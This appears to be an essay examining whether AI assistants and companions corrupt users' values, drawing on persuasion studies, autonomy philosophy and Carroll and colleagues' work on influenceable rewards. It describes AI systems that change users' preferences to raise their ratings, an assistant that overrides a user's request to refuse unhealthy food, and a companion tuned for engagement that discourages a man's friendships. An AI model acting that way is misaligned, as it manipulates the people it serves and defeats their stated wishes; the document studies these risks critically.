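Each group's weight is the number of questions about it. A positive result means a person values their own interests more than their relations with others.

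In each of three rounds, the 200 American participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice and answered a third of the questionnaire. One dilemma came from a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability and had just signed a lease on a home two hours away. In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The model had instructions to help them think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of points already in the dilemma.

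After the conversations, people's priorities shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more (about a third to a half of a standard deviation) than they did among people who had read the summary. Most of this difference came from self-enhancement. All three models had much the same effect. People's ratings of the model did not predict who shifted. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

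Ruth moved in this direction, which also matches a pattern in what models recommend. *Growth First, Care Second* (2026) tested language models on everyday dilemmas from online forums and found that they consistently ranked exploration and growth above benevolence and connection.

But a shift that fades before the end of a half-hour session isn't a change in a lasting standard. The conversation probably made people briefly more aware of some values they already held. That could still matter if they make decisions during that time. If Ruth resigned her council seat just after talking with her assistant, the resignation would outlast the shift, and she might come to value her free evenings more because she had chosen them. A year of such decisions could turn many temporary shifts into a lasting one. This is speculation, though short interventions can sometimes have longer effects. Rahman and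 colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise, without AI, that was designed to change people's values and still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence that repetition matters. People judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI system's answer each time. They became more biased themselves. But this task is much simpler than deciding how much one owes one's father, so the result may not extend to values.

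No known study measures the same users' values over months of ordinary AI use. The longest follow-up of persuasion measured opinions after isolated conversations, and the year-long survey of Character.AI users measured companionship and well-being. The experiments show that AI can change attitudes and briefly shift people's value priorities, but whether it changes values over a year is unknown.

### Profiles and profitable preferences

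Many people expect personalized systems to be the exception. They suspect that a system that learns users' tastes and earns money from their behavior will gradually move them towards the most profitable preferences. The evidence for the separate steps of this hypothesis is uneven.

The simulation by Williams and colleagues is reasonable evidence that training can make models pursue whatever is rewarded, even at users' expense. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a model trained to predict changes of opinion made a chatbot more convincing. A company could train a similar model to predict purchases, and researchers have already shown that AI can persuade people to buy things.

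The evidence that a personal profile makes AI much more persuasive is weaker and more mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's personalities or moral outlook were effective in marketing, politics and health. In a debate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that the model did better than human opponents when it had personal information about the listener. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single generic one. The much larger 2025 experiments found a gain of 0.43 points, which is close to zero.

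Those profiles, however, contained only a few facts about someone's age and politics and a paragraph explaining one opinion. A year of conversations about her sister, her father and her work would reveal far more. The experiments therefore show that knowing a little about a stranger hardly helps a persuader, but they are much weaker evidence about how persuasive an assistant could be with that much information about its user.

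The hypothesis is also true only if the changes last and accumulate, and the effects of single conversations mostly fade. A company also may not need to change anyone's preferences. If it can predict that Ruth will want a spa weekend, it can sell her one without first making her care less about her family. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to personalized or unpersonalized assistants and track their priorities and spending for a long time.

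Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, lists psychological manipulation and the locking in of existing values among the risks of personalization. She argues that developers can manage these risks by limiting what a system may adapt. Locking in existing values is almost the opposite of the hypothesis, because an assistant that kept reflecting Ruth's old priorities back to her might have made her less likely to change.

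AI persuasion involves no coercion, and people can end the conversation. The AI usually gives reasons, but it can hide which side it was instructed to favour, leave out the other side, and influence people without their noticing when they write with its help. Whoever deploys it may benefit, but the measured effects are mostly on opinions and fade with time, and there is no good evidence yet that it permanently changes people's values or harms them by their own standards.

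## What consent, gradualness and later approval show

In defense of Ruth's assistant, she agreed to use it, changed slowly and is glad of the result. These facts rule out some kinds of wrong, since nobody locked her up or altered her mind overnight, and she isn't asking for her old life back. But many smokers could say for years that they chose to smoke, formed the habit gradually and were glad of it. How much Ruth's consent and approval prove depends on what she agreed to, which changes she approved, and whether the change itself produced the approval.

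### Agreeing to a product and agreeing to a change

When Ruth accepted the terms of service, she agreed to let a company process her messages and send her replies, but not to care less about family duty. Nobody had mentioned that possibility, and she had no reason to expect it. Similarly, a patient who consents to a knee operation has not consented to having his tonsils removed, even if he would be happy to lose them.

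Some commitments do include consent to change. A woman who enters a convent or starts psychotherapy expects to change, and may be doing it for that reason. Ruth's consent falls somewhere between that woman's and the patient's. If she asks whether she owes her father her Sundays, she invites an answer that could change her mind, and she has little reason to complain if it does. But she didn't invite such an answer when she asked about a letter to a client and the assistant reminded her to look after herself.

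In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe two attitudes that this kind of consent ignores. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a man might notice racist instincts in himself and wish he didn't have them. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences change. Someone might be happy to become an opera lover by listening to opera, but object strongly to becoming one through hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence interferes with people's autonomy because it leaves them with preferences whose origin they can't understand.

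Ruth likes her new priorities, so her meta-preferences support them. Neither she nor we know whether her preference-change preferences do, because she has never seen how the change came about.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that a recommendation system ask permission before showing someone an item, if it could predict how the item would change them. The request would work much like a film classification, which warns viewers about what is coming. The system could also tell users what it thinks they like, so that they could correct it. Ashton and Franklin don't want to prevent all preference change, because people welcome some changes. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. Under this proposal, Ruth's assistant could have told her in February that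 people who discuss their families with it for months tend to put less weight on family duty, and asked whether she wanted to continue. If she had said yes, her consent would have covered far more than it does now.

Nobody can yet make that prediction. People would also probably dismiss frequent warnings about their values without reading them, as they do with cookie notices. A more serious weakness, which Ashton and Franklin themselves point out, is that a system could first change a user's meta-preferences and then get her honest permission for everything else. They think meta-preferences are fairly stable. A burger bar on the corner may change what a man wants for lunch without changing his wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. Nobody knows how easily a recommendation system could change meta-preferences. But an assistant that often brings up a woman's right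 to look after herself may be influencing what sort of person she wants to be, and her permission for later changes would then partly reflect that influence.

### Three points a month

Suppose that in January Ruth rates the importance of family duty at 80 out of 100, and says she would refuse to use any product that would move that rating by more than 10 points. Over the next year the rating falls by 3 points a month. At the end of each month she considers the latest change, finds it small and reasonable, and carries on. By the end of April the rating has fallen 12 points, which is over her limit. After a year it has fallen 36 points, to 44.

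Ruth approved twelve changes of 3 points each, but nobody asked her about a total change of 36. If someone approves *n* steps, none larger than *d*, we can infer only that the total is no larger than *n* × *d*. Her limit of 10 points, applied separately to each month, would allow up to 120 points of change in a year, which is more than the entire 100-point scale. A limit on each step therefore does not protect her from a large change overall.

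The person judging the steps also changes. By December, Ruth rates family duty at 47, so a fall to 44 looks slight to her, though in January she would have seen 44 as a collapse. Earlier steps can also make later ones easier to accept. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people who have invested in a course of action tend to persist with it even when stopping would be better. Once Ruth has cancelled a dozen Sundays, it is more comfortable for her to think they mattered less than she used to believe.

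She may not notice the steps at all, because moral judgments already waver from week to week. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the choices in every session and analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying their decisions by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

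These were choices between patients rather than ratings of a value, but they suggest that a drift of 3 points a month would be easy to mistake for ordinary wavering. The difference shows only over a longer period. If Ruth moved 3 points up or down at random each month, she would end the year about 8 points from where she started, on average, whereas steady movement in one direction would take her 36 points away. To notice that, she would have to compare her views with those she held last January, and the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that her memory of those views may have shifted too.

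Defenders of gradual change can reasonably reply that ordinary maturing also consists of small changes that add up to a large one. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents care more than adults about novelty and their friends' approval, and that people become more self-controlled as they get older. A 15-year-old boy might be appalled at the thought of spending his Saturday nights at home with a baby. If his priorities shift by 3 points a year, he will be 45 points away from his old self at 30, and may be very happy with the change. Letting earlier selves forbid any large change would prevent people from growing up.

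The reply is a good answer to the view that gradual change is suspicious in itself. The stepwise example shows only that approving each step is different from approving the whole, which may still be good. But the reply also means that Ruth's defenders can't use gradualness as an excuse, because people become addicted to cigarettes gradually too. A limit on total change since January would have stopped Ruth's values from changing further in April, but a similar limit would also have stopped the boy's before he was 20.

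### The willing addict

If nobody approved the whole change in advance, perhaps it is enough that Ruth approves of it now. The best-known philosophical support for this view is Harry Frankfurt's article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have another desire. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

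Frankfurt imagined two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving, and feels helpless when he does. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he wanted not to act on the craving. But on Frankfurt's view he still takes it freely and is responsible for doing so, because he has made the desire his own. Similarly, Ruth's wish for quiet Sundays is her own if she wants to act on it.

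Frankfurt's account explains why a craving can feel alien to the person who has it while love for a child does not. The main objection is that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why it should have special authority. If Ruth's wish for quiet needs approval from a higher desire before it counts as hers, the higher desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that the series stops when a person is wholehearted, meaning that she no longer wishes to question what she wants.

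But an outsider can also make someone wholehearted about a value. Frankfurt accepted this, and held that a person could be responsible for acting on his character even if a manipulator had produced all of it. On this view, a prisoner who wholeheartedly adopts his captors' creed holds it as his own, even if he adopted it because he was chained and deprived of sleep. Anyone who thinks the prisoner's values were corrupted must either deny that the creed is his own or accept that a value can be both a person's own and corrupt. Either way, wholehearted approval isn't enough to clear the captors of corrupting his values, so it isn't enough to clear Ruth's assistant either.

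### Learning how the change came about

John Christman tried to repair the account by including the person's history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed asking whether someone would have resisted a desire's development if she had paid attention to it at the time. She must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, with nothing impairing her ability to reflect. In later work, Christman asked instead whether she would feel alienated from a trait after considering how she came to have it.

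This test works well for the ordinary smoker. A man who learns that a company adjusted the nicotine in his cigarettes to keep him hooked is likely to be angry, even if he was enjoying them an hour earlier. To apply the test to Ruth, we could show her a year of her conversations with the assistant, along with a count of how often it raised each consideration. Suppose it had mentioned her need for rest 400 times and her father's feelings nine times. If she said this was no way to decide how to treat her father, her earlier satisfaction would count for little. If she read it all and still thought the assistant had helped her, she would be approving of the process as well as the result, and her sister's case would be much weaker.

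However, by the time Ruth reads the tally, the conversations have already changed her. They may have changed what she thinks of such influence, just as Ashton and Franklin fear that a system could change a user's meta-preferences. Christman excluded cases in which something impairs the person's reflection, but to apply that condition we need to know which influences impair it, and Ruth and her sister disagree about that.

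The test can also wrongly classify a value as corrupted. A violinist might learn that she practised as a child only because her mother lied to her, saying she had exceptional talent. She could resent the lie for the rest of her life and still rightly think of her love of music as her own.

The best conditions for reflection are not obvious. Franklin and colleagues note that scholars in many fields appeal to what people would prefer if they were calm, rational and fully informed. But trusting one's calm judgments over one's emotional ones is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their true wishes emerge when they are moved. Ruth might reasonably trust what she felt at her father's table more than what she worked out with an assistant at midnight.

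### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the most direct challenge to defending a value change on the grounds that the person later approves of it. Ann, a philosopher, works very long hours because over the years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly erase the values that compete with philosophy and give her Ann's instead. Beth then examines her new priorities and wholeheartedly approves of them.

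Ann and Beth now have the same values and approve of them equally. Mele concluded that Ann is autonomous with respect to those values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life. The two women differ only in how they acquired their values, so nobody could tell from their present attitudes which of them was manipulated.

Critics reply that nobody controls where their values start. Ann's parents and genes gave her a temperament long before she could accept or refuse it. If that doesn't damage her autonomy, it is unclear why the dean's interference should destroy Beth's. A defender of Mele can answer that Beth already had adult values and the ability to revise them, and that the brainwashers overrode both, whereas a baby has neither. This seems right about Beth on her first morning but less convincing as time passes. If she spends thirty years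 as a dedicated philosopher, tests her priorities against experience and keeps them, it would be strange to insist that they are still the dean's values and not her own.

Beth's case is imaginary, so it can't serve as an agreed case of corruption, but it can still be a counterexample to the claim that approval is always enough. Ruth's case differs because her assistant gave her reasons over a year and she could have rejected any of them. Mele's argument doesn't rule out that Ruth's approval is worth a great deal.

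### Approval as evidence

We can estimate how strong Ruth's approval is as evidence by asking how likely she would be to approve even if the assistant had influenced her improperly. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that it influenced her properly. We think that 90 per cent of people influenced properly by an assistant would be pleased with the result, and so would 80 per cent of people influenced improperly, because flattery is pleasant too. Learning that Ruth is pleased should then raise our confidence to only about 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)).

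Now suppose she stops using the assistant and spends three years among people who disagree with it. If only 30 per cent of improperly influenced people would still be pleased by then, her continued approval should raise our confidence to 75 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning explains why a thumbs up right after a conversation is such weak evidence, and why the judges in Miss Allcard's case gave weight only to her acceptance after she had left the convent.

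This way of treating approval also avoids dismissing everything Ruth says about her own life because the assistant might have influenced it, a common overreaction to manipulation cases. If we did dismiss it all, she could never defend herself, and her sister would win the argument by default. Ruth knows better than anyone how her Sundays felt, and her testimony becomes more persuasive as she gets further from the influence and learns more about how it worked.

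### When the person giving the ratings changes

Engineers face a version of this problem whenever they train an AI system to satisfy someone, because they have to decide which version of the person to satisfy if the system changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this choice mathematically. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, an AI system takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed formula called the reward function scores how good that step was. The system tries to get the highest total score.

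Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with the person's "cognitive state", θ (theta), which covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her judgments. The reward *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the rating that a person in state θ would give if the system took action *a* in situation *s* and brought about *s*′. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so two versions of the same person may rate the same event differently.

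Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He gives the system 10 points for each step at which it leaves him alone. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he gives it −100 but becomes a believer, and he then gives it 100 points for every further theory. Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time. Over two steps, it gets 20 points for leaving him alone and 0 for converting him. Over three steps, it gets 30 for leaving him alone and 100 for converting him, so converting him becomes the best policy.

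The same difficulty arises with an AI companion. Suppose a woman could either go on living among her friends or come to centre her life on a companion. The first row shows how she would rate the two lives before any change, and the second shows how she would rate them after it. The numbers are invented.

| | Life among friends | Life centred on the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 8 | 3 |
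| Changed self | 4 | 9 |

One rule is to judge each outcome by the self who exists at the end of it. If the companion leaves her as she is, she rates her life among friends 8. If it changes her, she rates life with the companion 9, so the rule favours changing her. Judging both outcomes by her original self gives the opposite result, because that self rates life with the companion 3.

Carroll and colleagues relate these rules to a philosophical debate about nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge could change people so that they approve of it afterwards, and suggested that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. In the example, the original self prefers life among friends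 and the changed self prefers the companion, so requiring both to agree leaves the matter undecided.

Averaging the two selves' ratings doesn't help much. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposed giving each self a weight and combining their ratings. With equal weights, the two lives tie, since (8 + 4) ÷ 2 and (3 + 9) ÷ 2 both equal 6. Giving one self more weight favours the life that self prefers, which is the one with her friends for the original self and the one with the companion for the changed self. To choose the weights, we would already have to know which self deserves more say. Averaging also assumes that both selves use the scale in the same way, but the companion may only have made her more willing to give high scores.

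A system that plans far ahead has more reason to change her. Suppose the transition lowered her ratings by a total of 20 points, and she then rated her new life one point higher each month than her old one. For a system that adds up her monthly ratings, the change would produce a higher total after 20 months. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with a single, irreversible change. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average, a system that adds up ratings over a long enough period does best by causing the change. Limiting the system to planning one step ahead isn't a reliable fix, because it may then choose clickbait to get the next click, even though its users will trust it less later.

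### Eight definitions and no winner

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible definitions of what it would mean for an AI system to serve a changing person well.

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her original objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
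| The person she would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, with influence on her forbidden | The system may be unable to do much at all |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One self that somebody has chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and bad influence remains possible |
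| Every self she could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often the only permitted choice is to do nothing |

They found that every definition either risks undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it should do nothing in many situations. The last definition extends Pettigrew's requirement of agreement before and after the change. Under it, the system in the companion example would leave the woman among her friends, because changing her would make her original self worse off. But this result follows from favouring inaction, and doesn't show that her original self was right.

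Serving only a person's original self can also be cruel. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original self would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The examples are small and artificial. They show that each definition can fail, but not how often they would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individuals to whole societies, examining how aligned AI interacts with changes in a population's values. Ruth's sister might also be using an assistant, for example, which would make her opinion of Ruth less independent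 than it seems.

The most useful result for Ruth's case comes from comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to do the same next time. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, yet many people would approve of the trainer, or at least find it much less objectionable than the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

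Since the ratings are identical, they can't justify that difference. The justification might be that exercise is good for Diana and false beliefs are bad for Bob, or that she can easily stop listening to the trainer. Consent and approval, in the form of ratings before and after, can't distinguish the two cases however we add them up. This is a formal reason to compare the circumstances of a change, as the casuists did, and to treat the person's own judgments as only part of the evidence.

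### Changes that no new fact explains

Another possible test is whether the changed person is better informed. If a man gives up smoking after learning about lung cancer, his later preference should count for more than his earlier one, and we don't need to ask which self has authority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that this test handles many changes of preference. Ashton and Franklin are also co-authors of that paper, so much of this work comes from the same few people.

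But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the test of information can't deal with what they call genuine value change, which can happen through drift, deliberate choice or a transformation in someone's way of life. After such a change, a person's preferences are no more informed or rational than before. If Ruth has learned nothing new about her father or her health, and simply gives her peace of mind more weight, the test gives no basis for choosing between her old preferences and her new ones.

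Some people deny that real values change in this way. They distinguish terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are means to something else. They think a person's true terminal values are the ones she would never want to lose or alter, and that what we call value change is a change in the means. Perhaps Ruth always wanted a good life for herself and the people close to her, and the Sundays were one way of getting it. Her sister could then ask whether fewer Sundays have made their lives better, instead of asking which Ruth is the real one.

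That would simplify the question a great deal, but it's hard to apply. People who hold this view may concede that real people are too inconsistent to have unchanging terminal values and often can't tell them apart from instrumental ones. Almost any conversion can also be redescribed as a change of means. A captor could claim that a missionary had always wanted to serve the people and had just found a better way. The view is also less lenient towards AI than it first sounds. If an assistant did cause someone's terminal values to drift, she would have lost something she wanted to keep, however pleased she was afterwards.

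Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging AI systems by the standards of a good assistant rather than by anyone's preferences. A good assistant admits that some choices are hard and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the person's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, as long as the means are acceptable, but doesn't manipulate them. This shifts the focus from Ruth's state of mind to the assistant's conduct, as the law of undue influence does.

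The proposal still needs an account of which means are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide that collectively. But under the proposal, Ruth's values can drift without anyone having wronged her. To show that she was wronged, her sister would need to show that the assistant did something a good adviser would not, such as leaving out her father's side because users had rated replies lower when they mentioned the other person.

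## Which features carry the verdict from the agreed cases to AI

Ruth's sister needs to find something in the assistant's conduct that a good adviser would have avoided. She can look for it by asking the eight questions. The table lists the answers for the three older cases and the three kinds of AI influence. "No evidence" means that nobody has done a study that could answer the question.

| Question | Prison thought reform | Engineered addiction | Undue influence (Miss Allcard) | AI companions | AI assistants | AI persuasion |
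|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coercion? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Concealment? | Little; the aim was open | Tobacco yes, casinos much less | No; the rules were open | Partly; some claim feelings | Partly; users can't see the effects of training | Often; it can hide which side it must favour |
| 3. Bypassed reasons? | Partly | Largely | Partly; obedience limited her own judgment | Partly; some apps use emotional pressure | Seldom, but it can leave things out | Seldom in debate, more in co-writing |
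| 4. Gain for the influencer? | Yes, political | Yes | Yes, property | Yes | Yes, when users return | Sometimes |
| 5. Other views shut out? | Yes | Usually not | Yes; outside advice needed permission | Unclear; heavy users see fewer people | Unclear; replies can omit the other person | Only within the conversation |
| 6. Free to step back? | No | Yes, but it gets harder | Yes, but her vows made it hard | Yes, though some apps delay it | Yes | Yes |
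| 7. Would the earlier self have objected? | Yes | Often unclear at first; most regret it later | Probably not | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| 8. Harm by the person's own standards? | Yes | Yes, for most smokers | Disputed; she let the gift stand | No good evidence for most users | Some regretted messages; no evidence on lasting harm | No evidence |

We need to know which answers explain why people condemn the older cases. Counting the yeses would only confirm that prisons are worse than chatbots. We should also be careful with Miss Allcard's column, because people agree only that her gift was suspect.

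The gaps are mostly in the last two rows, which require following the same people for months. An investigator can answer much of the first six by inspecting a product and watching people use it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls the ability of current AI systems to reshape preferences "as yet only poorly understood". Teng and colleagues call for studies lasting months or years. They point out that when people adopt the attitudes of those around them, the effect usually fades within about three days, whereas their chatbot's effect on moral ratings lasted two weeks. But this compares different experiments, and only 47 of their 53 participants came back.

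### Removing one feature at a time

Without force, thought reform resembles the revolutionary universities or the Unification Church's workshops, and people no longer agree on whether it is wrong. Many still object to deceiving recruits, but they disagree about converts who knew what they were joining. Force therefore explains much of the agreement about the prison case, but it can't explain why people condemn cigarette companies, which never forced anyone to smoke.

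Addiction without regret is easier to imagine than to find. Suppose a tobacco company had added a second drug to its cigarettes that kept smokers content with their habit until they died, so that hardly any of them would say they wished they had never started. Most people would probably think worse of the company, because it had taken away the smokers' best chance of noticing what was happening to them. The smokers would still get lung cancer and still care about their health. An imaginary product can't serve as an agreed case, but it suggests that regret is evidence of the wrong, and that the wrong can exist without it. If we also remove the harm, the habit becomes something like drinking coffee, which people don't condemn. Frankfurt's willing addict is harder to judge if his habit damages nothing else he cares about.

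Carroll and colleagues describe an AI version of the contented smoker. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. She ends up routinely eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start. If her health gets worse and she still wants to live a long time, she has lost something by a standard she has held throughout. If she has only stopped fretting about an occasional burger, a sensible friend might have encouraged the same change.

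We can also remove the gain from the undue influence case. Suppose Miss Skinner had urged Miss Allcard to give her whole fortune to a hospital unconnected to the order. Many people would see the gift as very generous, but others would still object that Miss Allcard had needed permission to ask anyone else's opinion. Gain is a reason to look more closely, but people can be harmed without it, as the Parkinson's patients were.

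The one feature that remains in all three older cases is that the influence weakened the person's means of correcting it. The captors stopped the prisoners' letters and locked the doors. Nicotine made smoking harder to give up, and "light" brands offered worried smokers an alternative to quitting. The convent's rules kept Miss Allcard away from anyone who might have argued with her. This feature combines the fifth and sixth questions, and it is close to Ammann's requirement that people be able to change course.

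In the prison and in severe addiction, people also suffered a loss that they recognised by their own standards. In Miss Allcard's case that loss is disputed, and people agree only that the order had something to explain. These cases suggest a working rule: we have reason to investigate an influence if it weakens a person's means of correcting it, and grounds to condemn it if she has also lost something by standards she held before and still holds. Three cases are weak support for a rule, so it has to be tested on influences that people accept.

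### Changes that nobody calls corruption

Schooling is compulsory and changes children's values slowly and deeply, and children often object to it. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse, who points out that school forces a child to mix with "numerous other coerced detainees". Yet hardly anyone thinks that an ordinary primary school corrupts its pupils, so neither coercion nor the child's objection is enough to make a change in values count as corruption.

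Someone who thinks coercion makes an influence corrupting can reply that children are a special case. Callard partly agrees. In what she calls the parental model, adults understand the point of education on the child's behalf. She thinks this suits young children but would be disrespectful to college students. So coercion might still be enough to condemn an influence on adults. But ordinary schools also send children home in the afternoon and prepare them to manage without their teachers. People do worry when a school keeps its pupils from meeting anyone who disagrees with it, as the working rule would lead us to expect.

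Friends influence each other with very little argument. A woman whose friends all garden may come to love gardening without anyone giving her a reason. Her friends enjoy her company, and losing them would hurt. So influence can be innocent even when it bypasses reasons, the people exerting it benefit from the relationship, and leaving would be painful. But if one of her friends begins to resent all the others, people who know the woman may worry about her, even if she is happy.

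A psychotherapist is paid to listen in private and hears only one side of the story. The patient may depend on her for a while, though a good therapist expects that to end. Patients usually want to change, and their values may change too. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a review, reports that good outcomes are associated with patients and therapists having similar but not identical values. This association can't show that the differences help, since patients and therapists with similar values may simply get on better. But it doesn't support the idea that a person's values are safe only if nobody with different values influences them.

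### Bill and the symphony

Learning to love music is the clearest case of innocent value change. Callard distinguishes two ways people change themselves. In self-cultivation, a person changes to serve a value she already has. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because refusing their food conflicted with her wish to be a good guest. In aspiration, a person tries to acquire a new value. Callard's example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect music to relax him or impress anyone. If he said he was doing it for the intrinsic value of music, it would sound hollow, since he can't yet appreciate that value.

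The classes and tickets take time and money from the projects Bill cared about before. By his earlier standards alone, he might be making a mistake. We would therefore condemn him if we put the eighth question only to his earlier self and not also to his later one. The abstract of *Proleptic Reasons*, also by Callard, similarly says that learning to value something new can't be understood as satisfying the values one already has.

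Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that such cases need a special theory. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he kept at it until he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, and they changed as running got easier and he noticed more to enjoy in it. But he agrees with Callard that people set out to acquire new values. Nobody has corrupted Bill, whichever of the two is right about his reasons.

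Unlike Bill, Ruth never set out to care less about family duty. Callard, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, counts a change as a person's own work if she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons, and otherwise as something that happens to her. But one of Callard's examples of the second kind is a woman who loses her accent over years abroad, and no one has wronged her. So drifting into a change is not a sign of corruption, and the assistant isn't at fault just because Ruth didn't plan hers.

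Bill's case does show something about what good influence looks like. Callard says aspirants need mentors because their grasp of the new value is weak, but that they also try to stop needing mentors. Her own best teacher would listen intently and then often reply only, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, and then find she had more to say. A student of such a teacher gets better at questioning what she learns, including what she learns from the teacher.

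Parenthood is a harder test for the working rule. New parents can't easily step back, and they lose sleep, savings and friends, all of which they valued before and still value. Yet hardly anyone thinks that having a baby corrupts them. This may be because they knew they were making a binding commitment, and because nobody is keeping them from other people's opinions. So the rule applies best where someone runs or designs the influence and could have made it easier to question, as is the case with companies that offer AI companions and assistants.

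### The harm of preventing change

The innocent cases also show what would be wrong with a rule against changing people's values. Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate value changes and preventing legitimate ones. In a longer version of the argument, she says that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing things they might come to care about would be authoritarian even if it never changed anyone's values, because it would deprive people of a say in who they become. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, she also argues that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

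Ammann thinks value change can be prevented without a ban. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which people lose sight of whatever their explicit measures of a value leave out. A student who attends only to her grades may stop noticing whether she is curious. In Ammann's AI example, George asks an assistant what hobby to take up. If it recommends only what suits the values he already has, or what makes him more predictable, he may never discover anything new to care about.

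Carroll and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which developers train a therapy chatbot to satisfy the preferences Charlie had at the beginning, when he approved of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot encourages those ways of thinking, although he would otherwise have come to question them. The problem is that Charlie's values don't change at all. An assistant that had kept Ruth's sense of duty at 80 out of 100 by steering her away from every doubt would also have weakened her ability to correct herself.

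### One man and two companions

Owen, an invented 41-year-old surveyor, moves to a new town and starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings. He cares most about his career and his friends, and hasn't drawn since school. Eighteen months later, he ranks drawing above his career and has turned down a promotion that would have taken up his evenings. He still values friendship as much as before. This story could have two versions in which his answers to a monthly questionnaire about his values match exactly, month for month.

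In one version, the company has, without telling him, tuned the companion to maximise the time he spends with it. When he mentions his Thursday football game, it says the evening will be lonely and asks whether those people really listen to him. When he says goodnight, it offers to show him one more thing. It also praises his drawings, and he draws more. By the end he has given up football and lost touch with his two closest friends, and he misses them.

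In the other version, the company sets no target for how much time he spends with the companion. The companion also likes his drawings, but it suggests he show them to someone. It asks how the football went, says goodnight when he does, and tells him how to close his account if he wants to. He joins a drawing class. A friend from football tells him he is mad to refuse the promotion, and they argue about it for weeks, but Owen doesn't change his mind.

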